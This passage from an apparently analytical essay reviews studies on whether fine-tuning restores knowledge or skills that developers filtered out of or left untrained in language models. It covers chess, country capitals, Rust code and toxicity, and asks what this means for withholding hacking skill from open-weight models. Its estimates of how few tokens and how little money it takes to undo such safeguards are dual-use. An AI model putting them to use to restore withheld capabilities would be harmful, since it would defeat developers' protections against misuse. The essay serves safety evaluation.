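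Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their original training to recover what a filter removed, but Maiwald and colleagues found that the share grows with size. If Rathi and Radford are right, filtering gets relatively easier to undo as models grow, which would make it a weaker protection for large open models.

Part of the disagreement may come from how each team trained its models. Rathi and Radford gave larger models more text, while Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. If every model needed a million tokens to recover, that million would be a smaller share of the training text for larger models in the first study, but the same share for all models in the second. Something like this happened in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments with filtering alone. The number of tokens needed fell only from 130,000 in their smallest model to 100,000 in their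 largest, but the largest had trained on nine times as much text, so its share was about a twelfth of the smallest model's.

The dollar cost of undoing the filter rose with the size of the protein model. But the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, uses 4.1 times as much computing per token as the next largest, with 650 million. Dividing the largest model's 14 to 24 exaFLOPs by 4.1 gives 3.4 to 5.9, which includes the smaller model's range of 4.1 to 4.6. The largest model may therefore have needed no more data than the next largest, only more computing per token.

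Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. If the number of tokens stayed the same, restoring a model 100 times larger would cost up to about $7,900. That might deter an individual but probably not an organized group.

### Facts left out and skills left untrained

These experiments mostly concern knowledge of a subject, whereas Anthropic's restraint with Opus 5 concerned a skill. Skills might return more easily than knowledge, because a model can assemble them from abilities it already has but can't deduce an arbitrary fact it has never read.

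Marosi and Antal (2026) tested both in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. In one experiment, they trained models on records of chess games but gave them no training on how to reply when the king is in check. As in Rathi and Radford's masking method, the models still read these replies in the text. The researchers later restored the missing training and counted how many tokens a model needed to reach a set level, compared with an untrained model of the same size.

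They did the same with country capitals in a language model with 7 billion parameters. In another model of that size, they filtered out 97% of the text about the programming language Rust.

| What was missing | Training needed, compared with starting from nothing | Extra training for a scrambled version |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to check, chess models | 0.1–0.8% | 2.4–16 times |
| Capitals of countries, 7 billion parameters | 1.1–1.8% | 12 times |
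| Half of the lost accuracy in Rust, 7 billion parameters | 2.1% | – |

The chess and capitals figures come from the most advanced models in each experiment. The chess share rises to between 3.1% and 7.5% if it includes the 50 preparatory steps before the missing training was restored.

The researchers used the scrambled versions to test whether the models were simply quick learners. In chess, they applied a fixed code to the correct moves. The resulting rule was just as hard to learn from scratch but made no sense as chess. Models that already knew the rest of the game learned the real rule much faster than the scrambled one, because their general knowledge of chess had prepared them for the missing skill.

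Models trained without a single example still had some of the skill. Marosi and Antal trained other models only on games in which no check occurred. Facing their first check, these models ranked the human player's move highest among the legal replies in 65 to 68% of games, compared with 68 to 71% for models with complete training. The models that had never seen a check were much worse at recognizing which replies were legal.

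The Rust result is the closest to hacking, because it involves working code. Before the missing text was restored, 18% of the filtered model's programs compiled, compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. After both models trained on another 500 million tokens of ordinary text that included Rust, the figures were 37% and 41%. The extra text was 13% as much as each model had already seen, and training on it would cost about $70 in computing by the rule of thumb used for *Deep Ignorance*. But these models had originally trained on only about 4 billion tokens, so they were far less capable than a commercial model of the same size.

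On these figures, facts were about as easy to restore as skills, but capitals are a weak test of missing facts. The training text still contained their names, and may have contained clues to which country each belonged to. The model learned the true pairs 12 times faster than scrambled ones, so it must already have learned something about them. A fact that appears nowhere else in the training text is more like a scrambled pair, because general knowledge does little to predict either. Isolated facts should therefore be harder to restore than skills, although the experiment did not test this directly.

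O'Brien and colleagues draw a related distinction between knowledge and tendencies, such as writing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. They found that filtering toxic text did not consistently make models harder to corrupt through fine-tuning. They suggest that a model can be rude without knowing anything precise, whereas scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents that a developer can remove. Hacking requires both precise knowledge of particular defenses and general programming ability, so filtering might protect against the knowledge better than the ability.

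Leaving a skill out still worked better than training a model to lose it. Chess models that had never learned to answer check needed 5 to 20 times more tokens to learn it than models that had lost the skill needed to relearn it. Some models that had lost the skill regained most of it within 12 steps of training on other chess positions, much as circuit breaking failed after training on unrelated articles. For an open-weight release, this favors Anthropic's approach of not training a particular skill in Opus 5 over its earlier attempt to reduce that skill in Opus 4.7.

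But the advantage shrinks as models improve. In one of the two runs with capitals, restoring the facts at three successive points in training took 22%, 12% and 1.1% of the tokens needed to learn them from scratch. Among models that all scored close to the bottom on the test, the score predicted only 53% of the time which of two models would need more tokens to recover, barely better than chance. Two models that seem equally unable to hack could therefore need very different amounts of training to learn how.

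Marosi and Antal withheld the training signal during pretraining, which Anthropic did not report doing for Opus 5. There seems to be no published experiment on how easily fine-tuning restores a skill that a developer left out of only the later, reward-based training. A model trained that way would probably need less extra training than the chess models did, since it would already have learned from examples of the skill. To carry out long attacks, it might still need many practice tasks with reliable feedback, and these can cost more to build than text costs to collect.

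A developer could measure this by extending the two-model test that would isolate the effect of cyber training. After comparing the two models' scores, it would fine-tune the model without cyber training on the tasks the other was trained on, in small batches, and record how many it needs to catch up. Repeating this with a third model, also trained without security text, would show how much more fine-tuning is needed when that text is filtered out. Without such results, nobody can estimate how much fine-tuning it would take to undo Anthropic's kind of restraint in a model whose weights are public.
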